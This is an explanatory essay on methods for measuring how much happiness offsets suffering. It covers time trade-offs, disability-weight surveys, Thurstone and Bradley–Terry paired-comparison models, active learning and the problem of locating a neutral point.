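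In a time trade-off, people give up some length of life to avoid a bad state. The respondent in the table thinks the year is worth 11 − 3 = 8 happy months, so she would accept eight happy months in its place. Health economists usually compare ten years in poor health with a shorter time in full health, and if six healthy years seem just as good, they value the poor health at 0.6. The method assumes that a month counts the same whenever it comes. If she counts every month after the sixth at half value, the year is worth only −3 + 5 + 3 = 5, so she answers five. The researcher then calculates 11 − 5 and concludes that her number is six, when it is really three. Another respondent, whose daughter is getting married on the last day of the year, may insist on all twelve months, which taken literally means that a painful month is as good as a happy one.

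The standard gamble brings in risk. In the usual health version, which *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* describes briefly, people weigh a risk of death against an improvement in health. For the drug in the table, a 75% chance of one happy month balances a 25% chance of something three times as bad. In general, if someone requires a chance *p* of the happy month, the implied ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). A cautious person who feels the same about back pain might require 90%, which implies a ratio of 9. Answers of 95% and 99% imply ratios of 19 and 99, although the person answering may just mean "almost certain" by either.

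The person trade-off is closest to the decisions that charities and governments make, but the answers can also reflect views about fairness. Respondents may give a higher number because they want to help the worst off first, as could happen in the charitable fund's vote. A respondent might also refuse to trade one person's pain for other people's pleasure, however many people would benefit, and so appear to hold a lexical view.

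### How researchers made the disability weights

The closest precedent for the forum proposal is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury worldwide. To add together the years lost to early death and the years lived in poor health, its researchers need a disability weight for each state of health. The weights run from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death), so two years at a weight of 0.5 count the same as one year lost to early death.

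*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that ten health experts judged 483 states for the 1996 edition, and that the scale rested mainly on person trade-offs. Critics objected to both the method and the panel. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) repeats the complaint that experts from mostly rich countries set weights for diseases they had never lived with.

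The 2010 edition started again with the general public. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports household surveys of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and a web survey of 16,328 people from 167 countries. Respondents read short, non-clinical descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. The researchers wanted weights for 220 health states. In the household surveys, they used the 108 that they could describe in 35 words or fewer and present as lasting a lifetime. Each household respondent compared 15 random pairs.

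The researchers turned the choices into scores with a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled scores (1 would be perfect agreement), except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Scores from the web survey, in which 93% of respondents had higher education, correlated at 0.89 with scores from Pemba Island in Tanzania, where 35% of respondents had no schooling. This strong agreement suggests that almost anyone can answer pairwise questions.

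But knowing which of two people is healthier does not show how either compares with being dead. To fix the ends of the scale, Salomon and colleagues added population health equivalence questions for 30 of the states in one version of the web survey. These are person trade-offs posed as a choice. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes how they work. One programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and another prevented a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting a lifelong illness that does not kill. Respondents say which programme did more for the population's health. If they split evenly at 2,000, the lifelong illness is about half as bad as death, so its weight is about 0.5.

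The weights ranged from below 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. About a quarter were below 0.05, so more than twenty years in one of those states count the same as one year lost to death. Nobody in the household surveys answered the equivalence questions, so the agreement between countries covers only comparisons between illnesses. The authors say they cannot tell whether people in different countries weigh illness against death in the same way.

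Haagsma and colleagues repeated the web survey with 30,660 members of the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The pairwise comparisons worked well again, and each country's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.94 or higher, but the equivalence questions failed. Raising the number of people spared the illness from 1,500 to 10,000 should have led many more respondents to choose that programme, but the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made little difference. Haagsma and colleagues think many people were answering at random. The volunteers in 2010 had done better, perhaps because most were highly educated and interested enough to seek out the survey.

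In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) pooled the old and new comparisons to produce weights for 235 states. They used the 2010 volunteers' responses to set the scale, and acknowledge that it depends on a small number of responses. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, still describes the same surveys and anchoring questions.

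The revision also showed how much the wording matters. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers revised its description to mention trouble communicating and relating to other people. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 once the description mentioned incontinence. For the 185 states with unchanged descriptions, the old and new weights correlated at 0.992.

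Researchers have since run large surveys in other countries. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, asked 37,318 people about 231 health states, and Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 people. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights differed significantly from the global weights of 2010.

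The forum proposal can use the pairwise questions with some confidence, but an exchange rate depends on questions like the ones that failed in Europe. To measure suffering, the questions also have to be about who feels worse rather than who is healthier. The disability weights measure loss of *health*, and Haagsma and colleagues found that profound intellectual disability got a lower weight than back pain, possibly because respondents did not think of it as being ill.

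### States worse than death

A disability weight cannot exceed 1, the weight for death, so the scale cannot represent any condition as worse than death. The equivalence question doesn't let respondents express that view either. Someone who thinks an illness is worse than death might prefer preventing 900 cases of it to preventing 1,000 deaths, but the smallest number of cases offered is 1,500. This is a serious gap for research on extreme suffering.

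In the ordinary time trade-off, health economists ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. People who think the state is worse than death cannot answer, because they would rather die now than live those ten years. Interviewers then change the question. In one common protocol, people compare dying now with living ten more years that begin in the bad state and end in full health, and say how many of the ten would have to be healthy for the two options to be equally good. Suppose a respondent thinks a year in the state is as bad as three healthy years are good. For her, 7.5 healthy years make up for 2.5 bad ones, so the value of the state is −7.5/2.5 = −3.

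Another protocol, the lead-time time trade-off, puts the good years first. The respondent imagines ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state, and says how many healthy years alone would be equally good. She values each bad year at −3, so the twenty years are worth 10 − 30 = −20 to her. She would rather die now than live them, but she has no more years to give up, so the researcher records −1, the lowest value she can express. Some researchers also compress the results of the first protocol by dividing the healthy years by all ten years, which turns her −3 into −0.75.

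She has not changed her mind, but her opinion has now been recorded as −3, −1 and −0.75. The order of events can also affect answers, since some people care a lot about whether a life ends well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list includes a literature review by Tilling and colleagues (2010) on protocols for states worse than death.

The average depends on where the scale ends, as it did with the slider that stopped at 100. If people answer in quarter-years, the lowest possible value under the first protocol is −9.75/0.25 = −39. If nine respondents value a state at 0.5 and one gives the lowest answer available, the average is −3.45 when the lowest value is −39 and 0.35 when it is −1. Whether the group appears to consider the state worse than death therefore depends on the protocol.

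### Wording for suffering and happiness

A question can give the pain and the happiness to one person or to different people. "Maria has a painful month and then four happy ones" largely avoids the issue of fairness, whereas "Maria has a painful month so that Nadia can have four happy ones" raises it. The safest plan is to ask both kinds of question and report the answers separately.

Questions about many people must also make clear whether those people already exist. Althaus asks about creating a utopia that contains some extreme suffering. A respondent may see value in making people happy but none in creating happy people. She would then say that no number of happy people justifies the new world, even if she would accept three happy months for a painful month herself. Althaus expects that writing "preserving" instead of "creating" would change people's answers. But they might change for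 an unwanted reason, since a respondent may vote to preserve a dreadful world if she thinks the alternative is to kill everyone in it.

The wording of a question also determines the respondent's role. "Would you accept this?" makes her the chooser, and she may say yes out of bravado or because she has plans for the happy months. "Should a doctor do this to Maria?" makes her responsible for hurting someone who hasn't agreed to it. "Whose five months were better?" makes her an observer. This last wording is best for a general rate because it leaves out consent and personal plans, though it also makes the pain easier to take lightly.

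The choice of respondents also matters. Salomon and colleagues (2012) discuss the options for illness. Patients know their own condition best, but they may have adapted to it and know less about the conditions they must compare it with. Health professionals know many conditions as observers. The public has a democratic claim to be heard when the results guide public policy. The gap in knowledge between people who have experienced a condition and those who haven't is much wider for extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests finding out whether people who have survived torture would relive it for any amount of good life.

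The descriptions should state intensity and duration separately. "A bad bout of back pain" leaves each reader to guess both, whereas "pain that wakes her most nights and makes it hard to think about anything else, for one month" specifies them and lets the researcher test whether answers change when the month becomes a week. In the 2013 disability weights study, it made almost no difference whether both states in a pair lasted a week or a lifetime (the correlation was 0.981). That result is reassuring for comparisons in which both sides last equally long, but it provides little evidence about trading one painful month for several happy ones.

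The changes to the hearing-loss weights suggest that the details in a description can affect answers. If a question describes pain with sleepless nights and lost work, but describes happiness only as "very happy", respondents will probably picture the pain better than the happiness. Naming a cause can also bias answers. Salomon and colleagues suspect that weights for drug dependence were high partly because those descriptions named drugs as the cause. Similarly, respondents may value happiness from a drug less than equally strong happiness from a wedding.

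Althaus recommends offering human flourishing, meaning happiness together with goods such as friendship and virtue, because many people see little value in bare pleasure. This makes the question more natural, but the answer then covers more than happiness. A researcher who wants to measure happiness alone could describe friendships, achievements and other goods as the same on both sides, and vary only how the person feels.

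Finally, the respondent needs suitable answers to choose from. For the trade in the table they could be:

- Maria's five months were better.
- Nadia's five months were better.
- They were equally good.
- I cannot decide.

If she still picks Nadia at the highest number of happy months, a follow-up question can ask whether any number would be enough, with "no amount" as one answer. This question should come before any request for a number, so that nobody has to invent one.

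"Equal" and "cannot decide" mean different things. One more happy day for Maria should be enough to settle the choice for a respondent who thinks the two periods are equally good, but it may not help one who cannot decide. Without these options, both kinds of respondent have to choose more or less at random, and the researcher may see a 50–50 split that looks just like a real disagreement between people with firm views.

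### Choosing which pairs to ask

There are usually far too many pairs to ask about. The 220 health states make 24,090 pairs, and each person in the household surveys answered 15. When the questions weigh suffering against happiness, varying the durations multiplies the number of questions. Twenty kinds of pain and twenty kinds of happiness, each with five durations, make 10,000 combinations of one pain and one happiness, even if every combination is compared only with dreamless sleep.

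The simplest solution is to choose the states at random. Haagsma and colleagues adjusted this by giving a higher chance to states that had come up least often, so that every state got enough answers. To estimate an exchange rate between pain and pleasure, a good share of the questions must compare a pain with a pleasure.

Random selection also wastes questions. Nearly everyone agrees that a stubbed toe is better than a broken leg, so asking another hundred people adds little. Active learning avoids this by having a computer use the answers so far to pick the next question. The respondent whose number is three accepts eight happy months for the painful one, so the computer tries four, which she also accepts, and then two, which she refuses. Three questions have narrowed her number to between two and four. But if she misreads the first question and refuses eight, a simple program then tries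 sixteen, twelve and ten, all of which she accepts, and settles on a number just above eight without rechecking her first answer.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested more sophisticated methods on simulated people. Each simulated person judged cases by 3 to 15 features, in most runs by adding them up with fixed weights, and answered 5 to 50 pairwise questions. In a real study of who should get a donated kidney, the features might be years on the waiting list or the number of elderly dependants. The researchers checked how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 other choices. One active method asked about the pair whose answer was hardest to predict from the current model. A Bayesian method maintained many plausible models and picked the question whose answer would best distinguish between them. Random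 questions served as the baseline.

The results depended on the kind of noise. When people had fixed values but made mistakes, mostly between options they valued about equally, the Bayesian method still beat random questions with a lot of noise, but the other active method lost its advantage. When people's values varied from one question to the next, neither active method beat random questions at almost any noise level.

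Keswani and colleagues also tested active learning with the wrong model, fitting a weighted sum to people who used if–then rules, combined features in other ways or relied on information the computer didn't have. Active learning still helped when the mismatch was small, but brought little or no benefit when it was large. With ten features, active learning sometimes did worse than random questions when people changed their minds after 20 or 30 questions, because it had used answers that no longer applied to choose its later questions.

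Lexical views are a likely source of this kind of mismatch. Someone who accepts happy months in return for back pain but never in return for torture is following an if–then rule. A program that assumes everyone has a finite rate may spend that person's whole session offering more and more happy months. These were simulations, so they cannot show how often this happens with real respondents, but they are a good reason to ask everyone some random questions and use active learning only for the rest. If people's views seem to settle during the session, Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving them less weight.

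## Turning choices into a scale

The survey produces a table of counts, showing for example that 73 out of 100 people preferred one kind of hour to another. Turning these counts into scores requires a theory of why people's answers vary. If everybody answered each comparison the same way, every count would be 0 or 100, and the researcher would learn only how the hours rank.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

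In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting many times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone supposed that the excellence she sees in each sample varies around a typical level, following a bell curve, and that she picks whichever looks better at that moment. She almost always picks the same sample when the typical levels are far apart, but changes her mind more often the closer they are.

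His law works out the distance between the typical levels, *S*₁ and *S*₂, from how often she picks the first sample:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here *x*₁₂ is the share of choices converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two fluctuations have sizes σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *r*. A generous mood that makes both samples look better than usual would make *r* positive.

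If every pair can have its own *r*, there are more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all the fluctuations are equally large and uncorrelated. If we use their size as the unit, the law becomes *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.414 · *x*₁₂. Thurstone thought this version good enough for "rather coarse scaling". He called the scale itself "at best an artificial construct", spaced so that the fluctuations form a bell curve.

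Thurstone's law describes one person who judges each pair many times, but surveys usually ask many people once. Thurstone allowed applying it to a group if perceptions across the group also follow a bell curve. He thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. A group in which some people hold a lexical view and others a symmetric one may well be split this way, making their answers harder to pool.

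People have applied the law of comparative judgment to moral questions for nearly as long as the law has existed. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone mentions applying it to the relative seriousness of offences.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in the 1920s. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the fields that have used such comparisons most. The model gives each item *i* a positive number πᵢ, its worth, and sets the chance that someone prefers *i* to *j* at

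*p*ᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An item with three times the worth of another therefore wins three times out of four. If an item's score *s* is the logarithm of its worth, the same formula becomes

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. In Thurstone's Case V, choices also depend on the gap between two scores, but a slightly different curve turns gaps into percentages. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar results.

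Suppose 100 people answer three questions about how they would rather spend an hour. Of these, 73 prefer an hour of great joy to a pleasant hour, 88 prefer a pleasant hour to an uncomfortable one, and 95 prefer an uncomfortable hour to one of intense pain. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to these answers. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the result, it is

*L* = *p*₁⁷³(1 − *p*₁)²⁷ · *p*₂⁸⁸(1 − *p*₂)¹² · *p*₃⁹⁵(1 − *p*₃)⁵

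where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of the majority answer to each question. The computer looks for the scores that make *L* as large as possible. For the first question, the best gap is 1.0. A gap of 0.5 would make the 73–27 split about 13 times less probable, and a gap of 2 would make it about 4,300 times less probable.

| Comparison | Choices | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap (Case V) |
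|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great joy over a pleasant hour | 73 to 27 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A pleasant hour over an uncomfortable one | 88 to 12 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| An uncomfortable hour over intense pain | 95 to 5 | 19 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

With the pleasant hour set at 0, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.0 for great joy, −2.0 for the uncomfortable hour and −4.9 for intense pain. This zero is chosen for convenience and is not the neutral point.

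The largest gap is also the least certain, because it depends on the five people who chose the pain. If only two had chosen it, the gap would be 3.9 instead of 2.9. Thurstone noticed this problem and proposed giving less weight to nearly unanimous results.

The model assumes that each experience has one position on a single line, the same for all respondents. It also assumes that answers do not influence one another and that the choice between two experiences depends only on the gap between their positions. Odds therefore multiply. If the odds are 2.7 to 1 for great joy over a pleasant hour and 7.3 to 1 for a pleasant hour over an uncomfortable one, they should be about 20 to 1 for great joy over an uncomfortable hour, so about 95 people in 100 should prefer the joy.

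The three questions above cannot test this, because the model can fit any three counts perfectly when the questions form a chain. A researcher should therefore also ask people to choose between great joy and the uncomfortable hour. If only 80 prefer the joy, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

### Why a score gap is not a difference in badness

In the example, the gap between discomfort and intense pain is about three times the gap between a pleasant hour and great joy. These gaps measure how reliably people choose one experience over the other. People can be very reliable about small differences, so the step from discomfort to pain isn't necessarily three times as big.

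Practically everyone would rather stub one toe than two, and everyone would rather stub a toe than be tortured. If 100 people answer either question unanimously, a gap of 5 between the options gives their answers a probability of 51%, a gap of 10 gives them 99.5%, and larger gaps raise the probability further. The estimated gap therefore grows without limit in both cases, even though a second stubbed toe is a minor nuisance and torture is one of the worst things that can happen to someone.

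Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that keeps all the scores finite. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that somebody preferred to an item in the other. If the data do not meet this condition, statisticians can assume in advance that very large gaps are unlikely, or add half an imaginary vote to each side of a comparison. With the half votes, the gap between a stubbed toe and torture is 5.3 if 100 people answer unanimously and 7.6 if 1,000 do, even though torture is equally bad in both cases.

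The same problem can occur without unanimity. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three samples, A, B and C, whose perceived excellence fluctuates. The fluctuations are 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. 71% of judgements favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. A researcher who assumed equal fluctuations would conclude that the two distances were equal.

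This could easily happen with suffering. Most people have a much clearer idea of how bad a stubbed toe is than of how bad torture is. If their judgements of torture fluctuate more, a large difference between two kinds of torture might produce the same split in choices as a small difference between two minor injuries.

One solution is to include quantities in the options, as the equivalence questions for the disability weights did. If respondents split evenly between one hour of intense pain and 30 hours of discomfort, the pain is about 30 times as bad as the discomfort, provided that badness adds up across hours. Mistakes do not shift the point of an even split, as long as people make them equally often in both directions.

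### Turning scores into ratios

Some researchers instead try to get ratios from the scores by exponentiating them, which undoes the logarithm. In the example, the gap of 2.9 between discomfort and intense pain becomes a ratio of 19. But 19 is 95 divided by 5, the number of people who avoided the pain for each person who chose it. A researcher who calls the pain 19 times as bad is assuming that a ratio of votes equals a ratio of badness.

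The choices provide no test of this assumption, because other assumptions predict exactly the same votes. The pain is about 4.4 times as bad as the discomfort if badness grows with the square root of those odds, and 361 times as bad if it grows with their square.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, exponentiate their scores openly. UtilityBench is a set of 15,000 questions for testing language models, with larger penalties for mistakes that would do more harm. To set the penalties, Lei and colleagues had other language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and gave each question a cost:

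cost = 2 · exp(score − median score)

The costs run from 0.07 to 105, so the cost of the most serious mistake is about 1,500 times that of the least serious. Lei and colleagues argue that the exponential form follows directly from the Bradley–Terry model, and describe only the unit as a modelling choice. The exponentials do give ratios of worth in the model's sense, but this worth need not be proportional to harm.

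They also compared the models' judgements with those of 25 people on 1,500 of the questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71. This is decent evidence for the order. But a rank correlation ignores the sizes of the numbers, so it would have been the same if the numbers had kept their order but run only from 1 to 2.

Exponentiating the scores causes a further problem when some items are good and others bad. In the example, the exponentials of the four scores are 2.7 for great joy, 1 for the pleasant hour, 0.14 for the uncomfortable hour and 0.007 for intense pain. All four are positive, so an hour of intense pain would count as a very small benefit.

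### Comparing moral violations in Britain and the United States

The Bradley–Terry model is still useful for studying which things people consider worse and how far groups agree. One example concerns moral foundations theory, which traces moral intuitions to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory predicts that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five. Most of the evidence for this prediction came from asking people to rate abstract principles.

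In February 2022, political scientists tested the prediction. The polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, drawn from a list of 74. Each respondent saw six pairs and said which act was "more wrong" or whether they were about the same. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

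The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry models to the 23,535 answers. The models were hierarchical, meaning that each act's severity was the average for its foundation plus a deviation of its own. This helps when there are few answers about each act, because answers about other acts also inform its estimate. On average, each act appeared in only 256 comparisons in the British data. The models also included cut-off points for the "about the same" answers, so the researchers did not have to discard them or split them between the two acts.

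Respondents judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse on average than violations of authority and loyalty. But the foundation violated explained only 38% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States, so most of the variation was between acts that violated the same foundation.

The left and the right also agreed much more than the theory suggests. Their severity scores correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. The correlation was still 0.82 between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States. The corresponding British figure was 0.63, but it was very uncertain because few respondents there placed themselves at either extreme.

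In April 2023, the researchers ran a second survey in which 2,321 Americans compared abstract statements from the standard moral foundations questionnaire. This time the correlation was only 0.37 between left and right, and 0.05 between strong liberals and strong conservatives. This suggests that a survey on suffering should ask about particular pains and pleasures, because an abstract question such as "Does suffering matter more than happiness?" could make people seem further apart than they are.

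The study has limits as a model for measuring exchange rates. The acts were mostly non-political, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of all possible wrongs. Two groups' scores can also correlate highly when one group's scores are twice as spread out as the other's, so the groups could agree almost perfectly on which experiences are worse and still have very different exchange rates.

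### Asking how many times worse

A researcher who wants ratios can ask people for them directly. The mathematician Thomas Saaty did this in the analytic hierarchy process, a method for complex decisions that he developed in the 1970s. People compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme difference in importance), and the method calculates the weights that best match their answers.

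Suppose someone says that a migraine is 3 times as bad as a toothache, a toothache is 3 times as bad as a cold, and a migraine is 5 times as bad as a cold. If these answers were consistent, the last number would be 9. Saaty's method produces a compromise by changing the three numbers to about 2.5, 2.5 and 6.1. It also calculates a consistency ratio, which is about 0.03 here. Saaty regarded anything up to 0.1 as acceptable.

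But consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who squared all their true ratios would be just as consistent as someone who reported them accurately. The limit of 9 also cuts off high answers, as the slider's limit of 100 did.

The Qualia Research Institute, which studies conscious experience, ran a 2019 survey that asked for ratios with no upper limit. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. The institute's exploratory analysis and a later journal article, *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), use the same 97 respondents, so they are not independent evidence.

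The hypothesis is that people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as their mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. Respondents named their most painful and second most painful experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They then wrote how many times worse the first had been than the second. They answered similar questions about pleasure.

The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure, and about a quarter of respondents said that their worst experience was at least four times as bad as the next worst. For pain, 86% of respondents gave a higher ratio than their own slider ratings implied, and for pleasure 88% did. Ratings of 10 and 8, for example, imply a ratio of only 1.25.

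The article suggests that people use the slider evenly up to about 8 or 9 and squeeze everything more intense into the remaining space. This is plausible, but people may also exaggerate when asked "how many times worse". The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The median ratio of 2 is also weak evidence for a range of 100, because people compared only their top two experiences. Seven steps of that size would exceed a factor of 100, but the steps further down could be much smaller. The article adds simulations in which a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme experiences are fairly common, matches the answers better than a bell curve. These simulations compare only two main types of distribution and rescale all the ratios to run from 0 to 1, so they test how the ratios are distributed, not how large they are.

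The data also have more basic problems. Of the original 110 responses, 13 appeared to come from bots or people who were not answering seriously. The questions did not say how long an experience should last, or whether to count physical or emotional pain, so one person could compare two broken bones while another compared a broken bone with years of grief. The painful experiences people mentioned most often were a father's death and childbirth. On Mechanical Turk, a "Master" is a worker with a good record, not someone with a degree, but the article describes respondents as highly educated because the survey asked for a "master's qualification".

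The institute also tried to rank the experiences with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to rank Xbox players. If someone ranked childbirth above a broken arm, that counted as a win for childbirth. But an experience was included only if it was among somebody's top three. Terrible migraines could be included but ordinary ones could not, so the ranking provides little information about typical migraines.

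Some people who design pain scales also believe that the worst pains are far more intense than their scores suggest. The article cites a scale for cluster headaches, an extremely painful condition, on which a 10 is meant to be ten times as intense as a 5. If so, averaging scores can be very misleading. Two patients at 5 have the same average as one patient at 10 and another at 0, but the second pair has five times as much total pain.

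The article also quotes the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from 1 to 4 and thought of each number as ten times the one before. He explained this by saying that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting. That is one man's judgement, but it is easier to check than a bare "ten times worse", because other people who have had both stings can say whether they would prefer ten from bees or one from an ant.

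## Finding the neutral point and the exchange rate

In the example with 100 respondents, the fitted model gave scores of 1.0 for an hour of great joy, 0 for a pleasant hour, −2.0 for an uncomfortable hour and −4.9 for an hour of intense pain. The pleasant hour is at 0 only for convenience. To work out an exchange rate, the researcher still needs the neutral point, which she cannot find from her data however many people she asks.

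### Why the choices leave the zero open

The proof is short. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers experience *i* to experience *j* depends only on the difference between their scores. If we add the same constant *c* to every score, the difference becomes

(*s*ᵢ + *c*) − (*s*ⱼ + *c*) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

and every predicted percentage stays the same. The likelihood also stays the same, so the data cannot favour one value of *c* over another. A million respondents would show the gaps between the four experiences more precisely, but they would not show where the zero is. Thurstone's model has the same limitation because it also uses only differences.

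If the neutral point is at *n*, great joy is 1.0 − *n* above it and intense pain is 4.9 + *n* below it. The table shows the results for three possible neutral points.

| Neutral point | Great joy | Intense pain | Pain's distance from zero, relative to joy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +1.2 | −4.7 | About 3.9 times |
| −1.0 | +2.0 | −3.9 | About 2 times |
| −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.1 | About 1.1 times |

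All three fit the original choices equally well. If distances between scores measured value, it would take almost four hours of joy to make up for an hour of intense pain according to the first row, but little more than one hour according to the last.

Common sense narrows this down a little. If a pleasant hour is good and an uncomfortable hour is bad, the neutral point lies between −2.0 and 0, and the ratio lies between about 1 and 4.9. Narrowing either range further requires new information.

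Statistical software always prints a zero, which is easy to mistake for the neutral point. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of language models, shifted its scores so that they averaged zero. Doing the same here would put the uncomfortable hour at about −0.5. If the researcher then added torture to the list with a score of −10, the average would fall and the uncomfortable hour would move to about +1.2, making it look like a good experience when only the list had changed.

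Choices between gambles have a similar problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that someone's preferences under risk fix their utilities only up to a positive affine transformation. We can therefore multiply all the utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing any choice. The standard gamble about the drug gave a ratio only because the researcher had assumed that the alternative, a month of sleep, was worth zero.

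### Comparing experiences with a neutral state

The simplest remedy is to add a neutral experience, such as an hour of dreamless sleep, and ask people to compare it with the others. Suppose 69 out of 100 people prefer the pleasant hour to the sleep. The gap is ln(69/31) = 0.8, so sleep scores −0.8. If sleep is neutral, intense pain is 4.1 below it and great joy is 1.8 above it, a ratio of about 2.3.

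A hundred people are too few for a precise answer. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 0.4 in each direction, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.2 even if the other scores are exactly right.

More seriously, people may not treat sleep as neutral. A tired parent may choose it over a pleasant hour to feel rested afterwards, while someone else may dislike losing an hour of the day. The researcher should therefore specify that the hour of sleep is additional and leaves the person no more or less rested. They could also include an hour under general anaesthetic. If its score is far from that of sleep, respondents are not treating both as neutral.

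### Asking about death and about neutrality

Another approach is to compare life at a certain level with not being alive. Most research of this kind concerns whole lives, which people rate from 0 to 10 for satisfaction or wellbeing. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates of where the neutral point lies on such scales. Dupret and Plant work at the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing.

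| What respondents had to judge | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Where life becomes worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| Where life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
| Time trade-offs | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| Where they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
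| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. But the survey in Brazil, China and the UK makes up 88% of the weight in the second average, because it is large and produced two of the estimates. It also combined several definitions of wellbeing and is not yet published.

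The wording of the question greatly affects the estimated neutral point. The same pilot survey produced an estimate of 1.26 when it asked about life being worth living and 5.30 when it asked about the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Dupret and Plant show how this affects the value of saving a life. Saving someone who then lives another 30 years at a level of 7 is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 points if it is 2.

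The effect on trades between good and bad lives can be larger still. With a neutral point of 5, a year at a level of 1 is 4 points below neutral and a year at 8 is 3 points above, so it takes 16 months at 8 to make up for a year at 1. With a neutral point of 2, it takes only two months. (Both figures assume equal weights and equal steps along the scale.)

Dupret and Plant also explain why the neutral point can't be chosen without justification. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people who rate their lives below 5 counts as making things worse. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony cannot count as bad, because the scale has no lower numbers. A number in between avoids both results but must still be defended.

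Where the neutral point lies may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the natural neutral point is 5 on a scale where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, it may be up to each person to decide what level of satisfaction makes their life worth continuing. The same person could have different neutral points on the two scales, since they may think that a life they would rate 2 for satisfaction is about neutral for happiness.

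To set an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, the researcher needs the zero point for *experiences*. Questions about death are a poor way to find it, because someone who feels wretched most of the day may still want to live, either to see her children grow up or because she fears death itself. The *Mind and Value Research Agenda* of the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, asks a related question about whole lives, namely whether gaps in our understanding of what makes lives go badly prevent us from telling who is below the zero level.

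A more direct method is to describe one hour at a time and ask whether it feels good, bad or neither. The neutral point is then the score at which "good" and "bad" are equally common answers. This assumes that people use "neither" for experiences with no pleasantness or unpleasantness. Some may use it for an ordinary hour instead. If their ordinary hours are fairly pleasant, the neutral point will be too high, and the pain will look worse relative to the joy.

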